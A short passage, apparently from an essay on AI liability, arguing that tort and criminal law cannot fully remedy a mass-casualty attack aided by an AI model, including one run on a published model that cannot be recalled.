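Neither tort nor criminal liability could fully address some harms. If the attack had killed 300,000 people instead of 300, the same average award would come to $3 trillion, far more than a court could collect through any verdict or fine. Weil's punitive damages would help only if there had been an earlier accident. If the attacker had used a published model on his own computer, a court could punish the company for publishing it but could not retrieve the copies.
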